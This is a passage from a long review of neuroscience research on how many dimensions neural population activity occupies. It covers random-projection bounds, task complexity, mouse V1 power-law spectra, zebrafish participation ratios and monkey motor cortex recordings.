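Gao and colleagues connected this problem to random projections, a technique that replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter list of random mixtures of them. A random projection of a circuit would measure $M$ random weighted sums of the activity of all $N$ neurons. No electrode measures such sums, but if the neural manifold has no special alignment with the axes of state space, recording $M$ randomly chosen neurons distorts distances about as much as measuring $M$ random mixtures would. Mathematicians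 had already worked out how large that distortion is.

For any one pair of patterns, the chance that the estimated distance is wrong by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially as $M$ grows. $P$ patterns form about $P^2/2$ pairs, and the distances for all of them must be within this error at once. Because the chance of error falls exponentially, $M$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $P$, so each doubling of the number of patterns requires the same number of additional neurons.

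A smooth trajectory contains infinitely many points, but points closer together than a correlation length are nearly the same, so the number of distinct patterns is roughly the NTC. The proof must also cover the short distances between neighbouring points. It does so by dividing the manifold into small pieces, and it needs more of them when the circuit is larger or the task has more parameters. For a task with $K$ parameters, the required number of neurons is

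$$M = \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\left(c_1 \log \mathrm{NTC} + c_2 \log N + c_3\right)$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. Because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, going from a circuit of 50 million neurons to one of 500 million costs no more than going from 50 to 500. Precision is expensive by comparison, since halving the error requires four times as many neurons.

This formula is less firmly established than the bound on dimensionality. The original theorem is about the volume and curvature of a manifold, and Gao and colleagues replaced these with the NTC on the grounds that they are qualitatively related. They then estimated the constants from simulations.

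### Testing the formula on the two monkeys

Nobody can record all of a monkey's motor cortex, so Gao and colleagues treated the neurons they recorded as if they were the entire circuit. They took segments of 10 to 600 milliseconds from single reaches and compared the distances within each segment measured from a random subset of the neurons with those measured from all of them. For each subset size and segment length, they ran 200 trials, found the largest error in each, and took the 95th percentile of those errors.

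The formula implies that, for a fixed error, the number of neurons needed should rise linearly with the logarithm of the segment's length. It did so in both monkeys, and linear fits accounted for 83 to 98 per cent of the variation. Random subsets of neurons performed about as well as random mixtures, so activity in these recordings was not concentrated in a few cells. In simulations with sparser activity, the relationship was still linear but more neurons were needed.

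These results support the assumption that activity is widely distributed, at least among the cells that the electrodes picked up. They provide less evidence about the size of the circuit. A subset of 60 neurons is more than half of monkey H's "entire circuit", which is very different from 60 neurons out of 500 million. $N$ also never varied within an animal. If motor cortex contains a rare group of cells that fire only at particular moments and the array missed them, the recordings could not show that they were missing.

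Gao and colleagues estimated that about 300 neurons would keep the error within 20 per cent for the hypothetical monkey reaching to every point on a sphere. Their calculation used an NTC of 25.4, which counts the sphere twice, but the mistake has little effect because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the NTC. With three parameters and an error of 0.2, $K/\varepsilon^2$ is 75, so halving the NTC would lower the estimate by about 50 neurons if $c_1$ is close to one. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would raise the requirement from 300 neurons to 1,200.

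A later result fits the idea that mixtures of neurons are as good as single cells. An electrode often picks up several nearby neurons, and experimenters usually work hard to separate their spikes. Trautmann and colleagues recorded from monkey motor cortex and reanalysed data from three earlier studies without this step. Combining the neurons on each electrode distorted the estimated population activity only slightly.

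### Eighty neurons in visual cortex

The results above concern trial-averaged activity. For ongoing activity, Gao and colleagues instead require that the number of neurons and the length of the recording, measured in correlation times, each exceed the number of dimensions along which internal states such as attention vary. Their product must also be large enough to overcome the noise in single neurons.

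*Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* reports that the dimensionality of ongoing activity in the taste cortex of alert rats rose linearly with the number of neurons, but the groups contained only three to nine neurons. Almost any population would show a nearly linear rise over that range, because so few neurons cannot approach a ceiling of even a few dozen dimensions.

In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) analysed up to 80 neurons. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques facing a blank grey screen, and counted the spikes in 1,200 one-second intervals. They used factor analysis, which divides each neuron's variance into a part shared with other recorded neurons and a part of its own. They defined dimensionality as the number of directions needed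 to explain 95 per cent of the shared part.

The number of shared directions kept rising as neurons were added, from at most nine in samples of 20 neurons to as many as 22 in samples of 80. Shared variance remained a stable proportion of the total. One direction, in which the activity of most neurons rose and fell together, accounted for over 60 per cent of the shared variance. The five strongest directions changed little between 20 neurons and 80, so the extra neurons had mostly added weak directions.

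Williamson and colleagues also simulated two networks, each with 4,000 excitatory neurons balanced by inhibitory neurons. When they grouped the excitatory neurons into 50 tightly connected clusters, the number of dimensions levelled off at about 20 once they sampled roughly 100 neurons, and about 90 per cent of the variance was shared. When they connected the neurons uniformly at random, the count had reached 99 and was still climbing at 500 neurons, but only about 20 per cent of the variance was shared. A rising count can therefore come from many weak correlations with no dominant pattern. The monkeys' data looked more like the clustered network, although neither network reproduced the dimension along which nearly all the neurons' activity rose and fell together. The clustered network's count also rose throughout the range covered by the monkey recordings, so 80 neurons are too few to show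 whether the count in visual cortex would level off.

### A million neurons in mouse cortex

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) extended the range more than ten-thousandfold. They used a fast microscope to image up to one million neurons across the mouse cortex while the animals ran on a treadmill, groomed or did whatever else they chose. Half of the neural variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour, but the number of dimensions distinguishable from noise kept growing with the number of neurons, with no sign of a limit.

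They counted dimensions by shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which divides the neurons into two groups and the recording into two sets of time points. Using the first set, it finds a weighted combination of neurons in each group such that the two combinations rise and fall together as strongly as possible. It then finds the next strongest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, it measures how strongly each pair varies together in the second set. This shared variance is called reliable because noise private to single neurons cannot produce a lasting relationship between two separate groups of cells, and a chance coincidence in one set of time points is unlikely to recur in the other.

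Even pure noise produces a little variance that looks reliable, so researchers need a cut-off. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which applied SVCA to recordings from several species, counted a dimension only if its share of reliable variance was more than four standard deviations above the average in shuffled data. "Reliable" here means that a signal is shared by many neurons and persists across the recording. The animal may not use such a signal, and a real signal confined to one neuron would count as noise.

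Most of the dimensions that Manley and colleagues found have no known function. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, over 90 per cent of them were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input. These thousands of dimensions together accounted for more than half of the activity. They were spread across the cortex and fluctuated on timescales from less than a second to minutes. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggested hunger or motivation as possible causes but said of their purpose, "We still don't know".

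Vaziri also suggested that earlier estimates of dimensionality may have been low because nobody could record enough neurons. That may be true of ongoing activity, but it does not follow for the reaching monkeys. The mice had no fixed task, and nobody averaged their activity over repeats, so the NTC of a task does not limit the result. The same mathematics can be applied to a single long recording, with time as the only parameter, but the limit is then very high: an hour of activity with a correlation length of one second could occupy about 2,900 dimensions. Under those conditions, Gao and colleagues' theory would also predict more dimensions from more neurons.

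### Why the participation ratio levels off

Other recordings of ongoing activity seem to contradict the mouse result. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues imaged nearly the whole brain of each of six larval zebrafish for about 15 minutes. Five fish, with their heads held still, tried to hunt a single-celled prey that the experimenters steered with magnets, and the sixth had nothing to look at. The participation ratio grew and then levelled off as Wang and colleagues included more randomly chosen cells.

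They explain this with a formula. For a large random sample, the participation ratio approaches

$$PR_{\infty} = \frac{\langle \sigma_i^2 \rangle^2}{\langle C_{ij}^2 \rangle}$$

where $\langle \sigma_i^2 \rangle$ is the average variance of a neuron and $\langle C_{ij}^2 \rangle$ is the average squared covariance between two different neurons. Suppose every neuron has a variance of 1 and the typical correlation between two neurons, positive or negative, is 0.1. The limit is then 1/0.01, or 100. A sample of 100 neurons gives a participation ratio of about 50, a sample of 1,000 gives about 91, and a million neurons give just under 100.

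The participation ratio must level off in any population where the average squared covariance stays constant as more neurons are sampled. It would keep rising only if correlations became weaker in larger circuits, as they do in some models that balance excitation and inhibition. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* found that the ratio, extrapolated beyond the recorded cells, grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

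How experimenters choose neurons also matters. Wang and colleagues compared random samples with samples that grew outwards from one region. Neighbouring neurons tend to behave alike, so a small region has large covariances and a low participation ratio, which rises as the region expands to include less similar cells. If nearby neurons have closely related functions, as in parts of the cortex, widening the microscope's field of view could make the participation ratio seem to grow without limit, even though it would level off in increasingly large random samples of the same tissue.

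The fish data have limited resolution. Researchers imaged only about 2,000 spots in each fish, and each spot probably covered several neurons, which could blur the fine-grained patterns that Manley and colleagues described. But Wang and colleagues found similar results in mouse recordings with single-neuron resolution, so blurring is unlikely to be the main explanation for the fish results.

### Counting dimensions and weighing them

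Much of the disagreement between the mouse and fish studies disappears when one applies the same measure to both. In their reply to reviewers, Wang and colleagues point out that Manley and colleagues' own PCA-based estimate levels off too. The mouse result itself implies a low limit. If 16 dimensions hold half of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 64, however many thousands of dimensions share the other half. (The sum of squared variances is smallest when the 16 are equal, at 1/32 of the total each, and 16 × (1/32)² is 1/64.)

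SVCA gives a much higher number because it counts every dimension it can detect, regardless of size, and larger samples make it more sensitive. A pattern shared across the population gets stronger with each added neuron, while independent noise does not accumulate in the same way. Suppose the variances of successive dimensions are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on indefinitely. A method that can detect variances down to 1/100 will detect ten dimensions. If a hundred times as many neurons make it a hundred times more sensitive, it will detect 100. Over the same range, the participation ratio rises only from 2.2 to 2.5, and it can never exceed 2.5.

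The fish data show that a limited number of dimensions dominate the variance. Wang and colleagues take the levelling off to suggest that the brain represents experience with a finite set of dimensions. This goes too far, because a series with infinitely many dimensions can have a participation ratio of 2.5, as the example shows.

Researchers also dispute whether the number of reliable dimensions grows without limit, and the choice of measure does not resolve this. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* applied SVCA to published recordings from the visual and dorsal cortex of mice behaving spontaneously. The number of reliable dimensions rose at first but approached a fixed value in large samples, and several ways of estimating it agreed. This contradicts the claim that dimensionality is "unbounded", but not the finding that cortex has many reliable dimensions beyond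 those that track visible behaviour. That finding matters more for the question of simple tasks, because trial averaging would hide most of these additional dimensions.

### A thousand electrodes in motor cortex

Results from motor cortex, the area where Gao and colleagues tested the theory, are harder to reconcile with it. Researchers recorded from four animals, using up to 1,000 electrodes, and counted the principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. The number kept growing all the way to 1,000 electrodes. Changes in behavioural context altered the low-dimensional structure of the activity, but the usual measures of dimensionality changed little as movements became more complex. The continued growth and the weak response to complexity are both unexpected if the task sets the limit on dimensionality.

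The choice of measure may explain much of the growth in measured dimensionality. Counting components up to a variance threshold was the least accurate of the methods that Altan and colleagues tested, and it is particularly sensitive to independent noise. Suppose five equally strong patterns account for 80 per cent of the total variance, and noise of equal strength in every neuron accounts for the rest. Reaching a 90 per cent threshold then requires including noise directions, and the total number of components needed is half the number of neurons: 50 for 100 neurons and 500 for 1,000. The participation ratio rises only from 7.6 to 7.8. Averaging over trials reduces the noise, but a strict enough threshold will still include some of what remains.

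The same effect could hide the task's influence. If a more complex movement added three patterns to the original five, the change would be hard to see in a count of several hundred. The recordings therefore do not refute the NTC bound, which limits the participation ratio of averaged activity. But they undermine the common practice of treating a PCA count as a property of the task or the brain area, because the count depends heavily on the number of electrodes. Measuring the participation ratio and the correlation lengths in the same animals, for simple and complex movements, would test the theory much more directly.

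Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the extra electrodes were useful. Decoders are programs that infer an animal's movement from its neural activity. When the researchers trained them on the leading principal components, which PCA selects without any information about the movement, adding electrodes brought only modest gains. Methods that used the movements to choose their directions separated different neural states better as the number of electrodes rose. With 1,000 electrodes, these methods could decode reaches accurately from less than 0.1 per cent of the variance. Part of this improvement may come from averaging out noise across more neurons, which requires no new dimensions. Even so, the result means that directions PCA ranks low, because they capture little variance, can still contain the information needed to decode a reach.

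In *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, Han and Bonner (2026) tested whether the dimensions with the most variance contain most of the perceptual structure, and came to a similar conclusion about perception.

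## Do richer stimuli produce higher-dimensional activity?

Gao and colleagues tested their theory by discarding neurons and cutting reaches into shorter segments. A more demanding test is to record the same neurons while the animal's task or surroundings become richer. Vision suits this test because experimenters can measure a stimulus's complexity without recording from the brain. A movie is a list of pixel brightnesses that changes over time, so experimenters can use PCA to count its dimensions, just as they do for a neural recording. The complexity of a movement or a decision is much harder to measure.

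### Gratings, natural scenes and noise

Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, began with 12 gratings, patterns of parallel bars that drifted in directions 30 degrees apart. Many V1 neurons respond best to bars at a particular orientation. For each grating, the researchers averaged the responses over trials and used PCA to find the activity patterns that accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. They then pooled the patterns from several gratings and counted how many were clearly different from one another.

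Describing the responses to two neighbouring gratings took 1.62 times as many dimensions as describing the responses to one. A ratio of 1 would have meant that both gratings evoked the same patterns in different amounts, and a ratio of 2 that they had no patterns in common. The number of dimensions rose more slowly after the sixth grating, because the last six had the same orientations as the first six but drifted the opposite way, and only 16 of the 183 neurons strongly preferred one direction to its opposite. Extra gratings therefore added many dimensions only if the neurons responded to them differently than to the earlier ones, which fits the theory of neural task complexity.

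Cowley and colleagues then recorded 61 neurons in one monkey and 81 in another while showing them three 30-second movies: a sequence of gratings, a film of natural scenes, and white noise, in which every pixel flickers at random. Explaining 90 per cent of the variance in the pixels took 24 dimensions for the gratings, 64 for the natural scenes and 459 for the noise. In both animals, the trial-averaged activity had the fewest dimensions for the gratings, more for the natural scenes and the most for the noise. Average firing rates can't explain this order, since they were highest for the natural scenes.

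The movies differed much less in neural dimensions than in pixel dimensions. The noise had 19 times as many pixel dimensions as the gratings, but the neural activity never exceeded 39 dimensions in the first monkey or 52 in the second for any movie or combination of movies. With so few neurons, the recordings could hardly have reproduced a ratio of 19. Cowley and colleagues compare only the order of the neural counts, since the absolute numbers depend on their thresholds.

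Whether natural scenes produce higher-dimensional activity than gratings depends on the length of the time window analyzed. In one-second windows, activity during the natural scenes had no more dimensions than activity during the gratings. Successive frames of a natural film are much alike, whereas at least three different gratings appeared every second. When the researchers shuffled the time points across the full 30 seconds, activity during the natural scenes had more dimensions even in short windows. A brief clip of a natural scene may therefore change too little to be a rich stimulus.

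The result could also depend on how dimensionality is measured. Zooming and panning changed the overall brightness of the natural film, so a few dimensions accounted for much of the variance, and many weak dimensions made up the rest. Counting the dimensions needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance includes many of the weak ones. The participation ratio gives them less weight, so it might have ranked the natural scenes lower.

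Cowley and colleagues found the same order when they fed the movies to 100 simulated neurons, each of which filters the image and adjusts the result for contrast and other effects. The ranking can therefore arise from how individual V1 neurons respond to images, without any special organisation of the circuit. But the recorded responses to different movies also overlapped more than they would by chance, and the patterns evoked by noise included most of those evoked by the other two. The researchers suggest that the circuit can produce only a limited set of patterns and that each stimulus evokes some of them.

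### 2,800 images in mouse cortex

A recording of sixty neurons is enough to rank three movies by the dimensionality of the activity they evoke, but not to measure how far dimensionality rises with a very large set of stimuli. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in V1 of awake mice. They showed 2,800 natural images for half a second each, then repeated the whole set. They also used much smaller or simpler sets, including 32 natural images, 32 directions of drifting grating, and natural images simplified to vary in only a few ways.

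With only two showings of each image, averaging leaves a lot of noise. Stringer and colleagues therefore used cross-validated PCA (cvPCA), which finds the PCA directions from the first showing and then measures the activity along each direction in both showings. Because the noise in one showing is unrelated to the noise in the other, the covariance between the two sets of values for a direction estimates how much variance the images caused along it.

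For the 2,800 images, the variance of the $n$th component was roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth. This is a power law, $1/n^\alpha$, with an exponent $\alpha$ of about 1. It has no natural cut-off. If it holds exactly for 10,000 components, the first ten contain only 30 per cent of the variance, and reaching 75 per cent takes about 900.

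Natural images have a power law of their own, in which coarse patterns of light and dark vary much more than fine detail. The neural responses could have inherited their power law from the images. When Stringer and colleagues removed that structure from the images, the responses still followed the $1/n$ rule.

### Why simple stimuli must give a steep decay

Stringer and colleagues also proved that the variance cannot fall too slowly if the neural code is smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the image causes only a small change in activity. This limit depends on the number of ways the stimuli vary.

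The simplest case is a stimulus with one parameter, such as the direction of a grating. We can describe a neuron's responses around the full circle of directions as a sum of waves, with one cycle, two cycles, three cycles and so on. If the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, these waves are also the principal components of the population. A small turn of the grating changes a wave of $k$ cycles by an amount proportional to $k$, so fast waves are much more sensitive to small changes than slow ones. If the wave's variance is $\lambda_k$, the total squared change in activity is proportional to

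$$\sum_k k^2 \lambda_k$$

The code is smooth only if this sum is finite. If $\lambda_k$ falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, the terms fall as $k^{2-\alpha}$, so the sum is finite only when $\alpha$ is greater than 3.

Stimuli with more parameters allow many more slow waves. With $d$ parameters, the number of waves with up to $k$ cycles grows as $k^d$, so the $n$th component has only about $n^{1/d}$ cycles. The terms of the sum are then $n^{2/d}\, n^{-\alpha}$, and the condition becomes

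$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

The table lists this limit for several values of $d$, with the participation ratio that would result if the variances followed the limiting power law exactly.

| Stimulus parameters, $d$ | Smallest exponent, $1 + 2/d$ | Participation ratio at that exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 16 |
| Very many | 1 | 58 for 10,000 components, and still growing |

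When Stringer and colleagues used simpler sets of stimuli, the variance fell more steeply, as the theory predicts. For natural images, the exponent was close to the lowest value that smoothness allows. They concluded that V1 represents images in about as many dimensions as it can without becoming oversensitive to small changes in the images.

This argument supports the idea that simple tasks produce simple-looking activity, and unlike the NTC, it does not involve the length of a recording. If an experimenter varies only the direction of a grating, the variance will eventually fall at least as fast as $n^{-3}$, even in a circuit that would use hundreds of dimensions for photographs. A steep decay in such an experiment is therefore not evidence that the circuit is simple.

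But the proof applies only to the far end of the spectrum. Even if the stimulus varied only in angle, very narrowly tuned neurons could produce a hundred components of nearly equal variance before the decline began, and the participation ratio would be about 100 instead of 1.4. The number of strong components depends on the width of the tuning curves, which the NTC takes into account. The two theories therefore constrain different parts of the spectrum.

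### Ten strong dimensions and a steeper tail

The $1/n$ result depends on cvPCA, and Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argued in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that this method is biased. cvPCA removes noise from the variances by comparing two showings of the images, but it chooses its directions from a single showing, in which signal and noise are mixed. Suppose the images cause a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another. If noise tilts the estimated directions by 45 degrees, cvPCA will give a variance of 2.5 for each, and the spectrum will look flat. In simulations that matched the mouse recordings, cvPCA consistently underestimated the exponent. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* describes the same problem and offers a different remedy.

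Pospisil and Pillow's own method avoids estimating the directions. It estimates the sum of the variances, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on, by multiplying responses from different images and different showings so that the noise cancels on average. It then looks for a spectrum that would produce all of these sums. (The first two sums are the ones that make up the participation ratio.)

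They applied the method to the seven recordings of responses to natural images, and a single power law did not fit. The variance fell slowly over about the first ten components, with an exponent near 0.5, and then more steeply, with an exponent of about 1.2. With cvPCA, the average exponent had been 1.01. The first ten components accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance, the same share as under an exact $1/n$ law, but their individual variances were more nearly equal.

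This makes V1 lower-dimensional by one measure and higher-dimensional by another. On average, 357 dimensions account for 75 per cent of the variance under the new spectrum, compared with 902 under an exact $1/n$ law. The participation ratio, however, is 1.68 times higher, because the strongest components have more equal variances. The 2024 preprint reported both results. The abstract of the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the representation as "substantially lower-dimensional", which is true by the first measure but not the second.

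The steeper tail weakens one of Stringer and colleagues' conclusions. An exponent of 1 is compatible with smoothness only if the stimuli vary in a very large number of ways, whereas an exponent of 1.2 requires only about ten. The steeper tail also means that V1 is not at the limit of what smoothness allows, so the limit no longer explains the shape of the spectrum. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the images and neurons might explain it instead.

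The ten strong components may be especially useful to the animal. Their signal-to-noise ratio was at least 4.9 times that of the average neuron, because many neurons carry the same information and their separate errors partly cancel. Another brain area could therefore read them much more easily than single cells. But about 70 per cent of the stimulus-related variance is in the weaker dimensions.

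Studies of other species have also found power laws, but they do not settle the dispute about mice. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but it used only 166 neurons and cvPCA, so the same bias could apply. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law in human brain scans, which measure the combined activity of about 100,000 neurons at each point. That power law extends over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. The most direct challenge to Pospisil and Pillow is *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, which used a different estimator and found a power law across more than 1,000 dimensions in both human scans and mouse neurons.

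The disagreement matters less than it might seem for the question of simple stimuli, because a few hundred dimensions for 75 per cent of the variance is still far more than the highest count, 12, in Gao and colleagues' survey of 20 experiments. However, Pospisil and Pillow's estimates are for natural images, and the evidence that simpler stimulus sets give steeper spectra still comes from cvPCA. Repeating that comparison with the newer methods would be a useful check.

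### Could a curved surface explain the high counts?

All of these analyses count linear dimensions, so the responses to natural images might still lie on a tightly folded surface that just a few coordinates can describe. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, using data from one of Stringer and colleagues' mice.

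Most geometric methods need close neighbours, which are scarce in high dimensions. Fadanni and colleagues used a method that needs far fewer points. It centres the data at the origin, rescales every point to the same distance from it, and examines the distances between all pairs. These distances vary widely on a circle but are much the same on a sphere with many dimensions, where almost any two points are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre. How closely the distances cluster therefore indicates the dimension. Curvature would distort the result, so they applied the method to many small neighbourhoods and discarded those that appeared curved.

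They first used cvPCA to remove most of the variation unrelated to the images, and obtained these estimates:

| Stimuli | PCA directions for 95% of variance | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 natural images (two recordings) | about 1,200 | 215 and 189 |
| 32 natural images | about 28 | about 20 |
| 32 grating directions | about 27 | about 12 |

The participation ratio was about 140 for the 2,800 images and about 5 for the gratings. Fadanni and colleagues found no sign of curvature and concluded that the responses to natural images form a flat cloud of about 150 dimensions, which supports Stringer and colleagues. Fadanni and colleagues also think stimulus complexity is a main influence on intrinsic dimension, partly because of their work with artificial networks trained on simple tasks.

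Comparing the two rows with 32 stimuli is fairer than using the first row, because 32 average responses cannot span more than 32 dimensions, whatever the pictures show. In those two rows, responses to natural images still had a higher intrinsic dimension than responses to gratings. The PCA count hardly differs between them because both counts are near the maximum.

The estimate of 12 for the gratings looks too high, though. These gratings differed only in direction, so the average responses should lie on a loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. Variation between repeats of the same grating has probably raised this estimate and may have raised the other estimates too.

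The test for curvature also has a weakness, because it can miss a folded surface that the images sample too thinly. It divides the distance from the centre of a neighbourhood to its nearest point by the typical distance between neighbouring points, and treats values above 2 as a sign of curvature. If the sampling is so thin that all the responses are nearly at right angles to one another, the value will be about 0.7, the same as for a flat cloud with many dimensions. In the mouse data, 95 per cent of the values were below 0.65. The test would probably have detected a folded surface with two or three dimensions, because 2,800 points cover such a surface fairly densely, but it might have missed one with 20.

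Fadanni et al. and Pospisil and Pillow therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One analysis tests whether the responses lie on a curved surface with few coordinates, and the other measures how the variance is divided among straight directions. A flat cloud of responses with an intrinsic dimension of 150 can have high variance in ten directions and steeply falling variance across the rest. Neither analysis is evidence that mouse V1 uses only a handful of dimensions for natural images.

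### When a stimulus lowers dimensionality

Dimensionality in the taste cortex of rats was higher without a stimulus than with one, the opposite of what one might expect if richer stimuli raise it. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* compared the five seconds after each taste with five seconds of ongoing activity between trials. Each taste was sugar, salt, citric acid or quinine, delivered directly into the mouth. The average participation ratio across 27 groups of neurons was 2.6 for ongoing activity and 2.0 after a taste.

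The recordings included many more periods of ongoing activity than repeats of any one taste, and more data can raise the participation ratio. But the difference remained when the researchers matched the number and length of the trials. It was greatest just after the taste arrived. Each extra neuron added about 0.57 dimensions during ongoing activity, but only 0.07 in the first second after a taste. The figure later recovered to about 0.38.

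The researchers reproduced the effect in a simulated network of 5,000 neurons, in which most of the excitatory cells belonged to 30 tightly connected clusters. With no stimulus, the clusters switched on and off in changing combinations, so the activity varied in many directions. A taste gave extra input to particular neurons and made the sequence of combinations more predictable. The average participation ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.4, though the researchers had not fine-tuned the model to produce this result.

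These findings are compatible with those from vision because the studies made different comparisons. The researchers calculated the participation ratio for each taste separately, and a single repeated taste is about as simple as a stimulus can be. The responses to two tastes could each stay close to a line and still span a plane when combined. The rat study also used activity from individual trials, whereas trial averaging and cvPCA discard most of the ongoing activity that made the rats' baseline dimensionality so high.

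The rat data complicate the theory of task complexity, because a repeated stimulus may suppress variation in neural activity. If so, a simple experiment could lower the dimensionality of single-trial activity both by having few conditions and by making the circuit's own fluctuations more uniform. The evidence for the second effect is limited, since no group had more than nine neurons and the average difference was only 0.6 dimensions.

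## Do richer behaviours produce higher-dimensional activity?

Behavioural complexity is hard to measure, so researchers have had to compare tasks that seem simple with tasks that seem richer. Their results appear to conflict. Two studies of monkey motor cortex found that activity stayed low-dimensional or stayed within familiar patterns when the animals did something different. A more recent study found more than 75 dimensions while monkeys only pushed on a handle.

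### From the chair to the cage

The obvious experiment is to record from animals that can move freely. In *Low-dimensional neural manifolds for the control of constrained and unconstrained movements* (2023), Altan, Ma and colleagues recorded from the hand area of primary motor cortex (M1) in two monkeys, using 96 electrodes in each. In the laboratory, the monkeys sat in a chair and used the force of their grip on a device to move a cursor into a target. In a plastic cage two metres long, they walked over a row of bars and took food pellets through holes in the door, when and how they chose.

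The researchers used two estimators that had done well in their earlier simulations. To estimate the embedding dimension, they shuffled each channel's activity in time, which destroys the correlations between channels. They then counted the PCA directions in the real data that had clearly more variance than the corresponding directions in the shuffled data. To estimate the intrinsic dimension, they compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more similar as the dimension rises.

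| | Laboratory | Cage |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension, monkey P | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Embedding dimension, monkey G | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Intrinsic dimension, monkey P | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Intrinsic dimension, monkey G | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Altan and colleagues call the increase slight and conclude that low dimensionality reflects how M1 computes rather than laboratory constraints. The embedding dimension was still low in the cage, but it rose by 43 per cent in one monkey and 59 per cent in the other. It was also still increasing as the researchers included more neurons, so the recordings may underestimate it.

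A bigger problem is that the cage behaviours may not have been much richer. The researchers expected them to be more complex and recorded from arm and hand muscles to check. The intrinsic dimension of the muscle activity was between two and six in both settings, and in every task four or five dimensions explained over 70 per cent of its variance. The researchers acknowledge that all of their tasks were relatively simple. Even the unrestrained monkeys repeated their movements when they walked back and forth over the same bars. If the behaviour became only a little more complex, the task-simplicity argument predicts a small rise in neural dimensionality.

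Other comparisons have found larger differences. Altan and colleagues cite recordings from the mouse cerebellum in which the embedding dimension was about four times higher when the mice stood, ran or moved their whiskers spontaneously than when they worked a lever. They suggest that brain areas differ in how they respond to the constraints of a task, but the comparisons also differed in behaviour and species.

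### The same patterns in several tasks

Dimensionality could also rise when an animal performs several tasks, if each task uses its own directions. Adding tasks that share directions will barely raise the total. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, tested this in M1 with three monkeys. In some sessions, the monkeys pushed against a fixed device with the wrist, moved the wrist freely or moved it against elastic resistance. In others, they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball, carried it and dropped it.

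The researchers recorded 45 to 91 units per session. For each task they found the 12 leading PCA directions, which explained about 73 per cent of the variance. On average, the directions found for one task explained 83 per cent as much of another task's variance as that task's own directions did.

Individual units were much less consistent across tasks. The correlation between a unit's activity in one task and its activity in another averaged only 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The units' firing changed from task to task, but the combinations in which they rose and fell together largely stayed the same. Patterns of muscle activity were also less well preserved than the neural patterns, so similar muscle commands can't easily explain the result.

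Gallego and colleagues argue that these combinations would be unlikely to survive a change of task if they were by-products of each task's constraints. They attribute the combinations to the connections between neurons. This is reasonable evidence that the circuit influences which directions the activity uses. It is weak evidence of how many directions M1 can use, because the researchers kept 12 for every task, whatever its complexity.

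The tasks were also similar to one another. The wrist tasks used the same joint and similar arrangements of targets, and the researchers could not compare wrist movements with grasping because they had studied them in different monkeys or with different electrode arrays. They mention a mouse experiment that compared reaching with walking on a treadmill and found no overlap between the two sets of directions. They attribute this to motor cortex being less directly involved in walking.

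### Seventy-five components for a push

Very different movements may use different dimensions simply because they use different muscles. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, avoided this problem by having two monkeys push in only one direction, forward against a handle that did not move. Pressing harder raised a Pac-Man icon on a screen, and the monkeys had to keep it on a path of dots that scrolled towards it, which set the force they had to produce over time. One monkey learned 12 such force profiles and the other learned 11, including steady forces, slow and fast ramps, and waves of up to two or three cycles per second.

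Almost everything measurable outside the brain followed the force or its rate of change, including the icon's height, muscle tension and feedback from the muscles. The researchers expected most existing theories to predict very low-dimensional activity. They recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, mostly with probes that have hundreds of recording sites, and averaged the activity over trials. In each monkey, it took more than 75 principal components to capture 90 per cent of the variance. For comparison, they recorded 134 motor units (each a motor neuron in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it drives) in one monkey, and four components were enough to describe their activity.

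### One push, several subskills

Amematsro and colleagues explain the high count by distinguishing the movement from the ways of controlling it. When the required force changes slowly, a monkey can watch the gap between the icon and the dots and keep correcting it. Errors in the slow profiles faded steadily over about 300 milliseconds, as expected with this strategy. A wave of two cycles per second leaves too little time for correction, so the monkey has to recognise the path and produce a learned force pattern. Errors in the fast profiles disappeared quickly and then came back, as they would if the learned pattern was slightly wrong. The researchers call each way of producing a type of force profile, or of correcting errors, a subskill.

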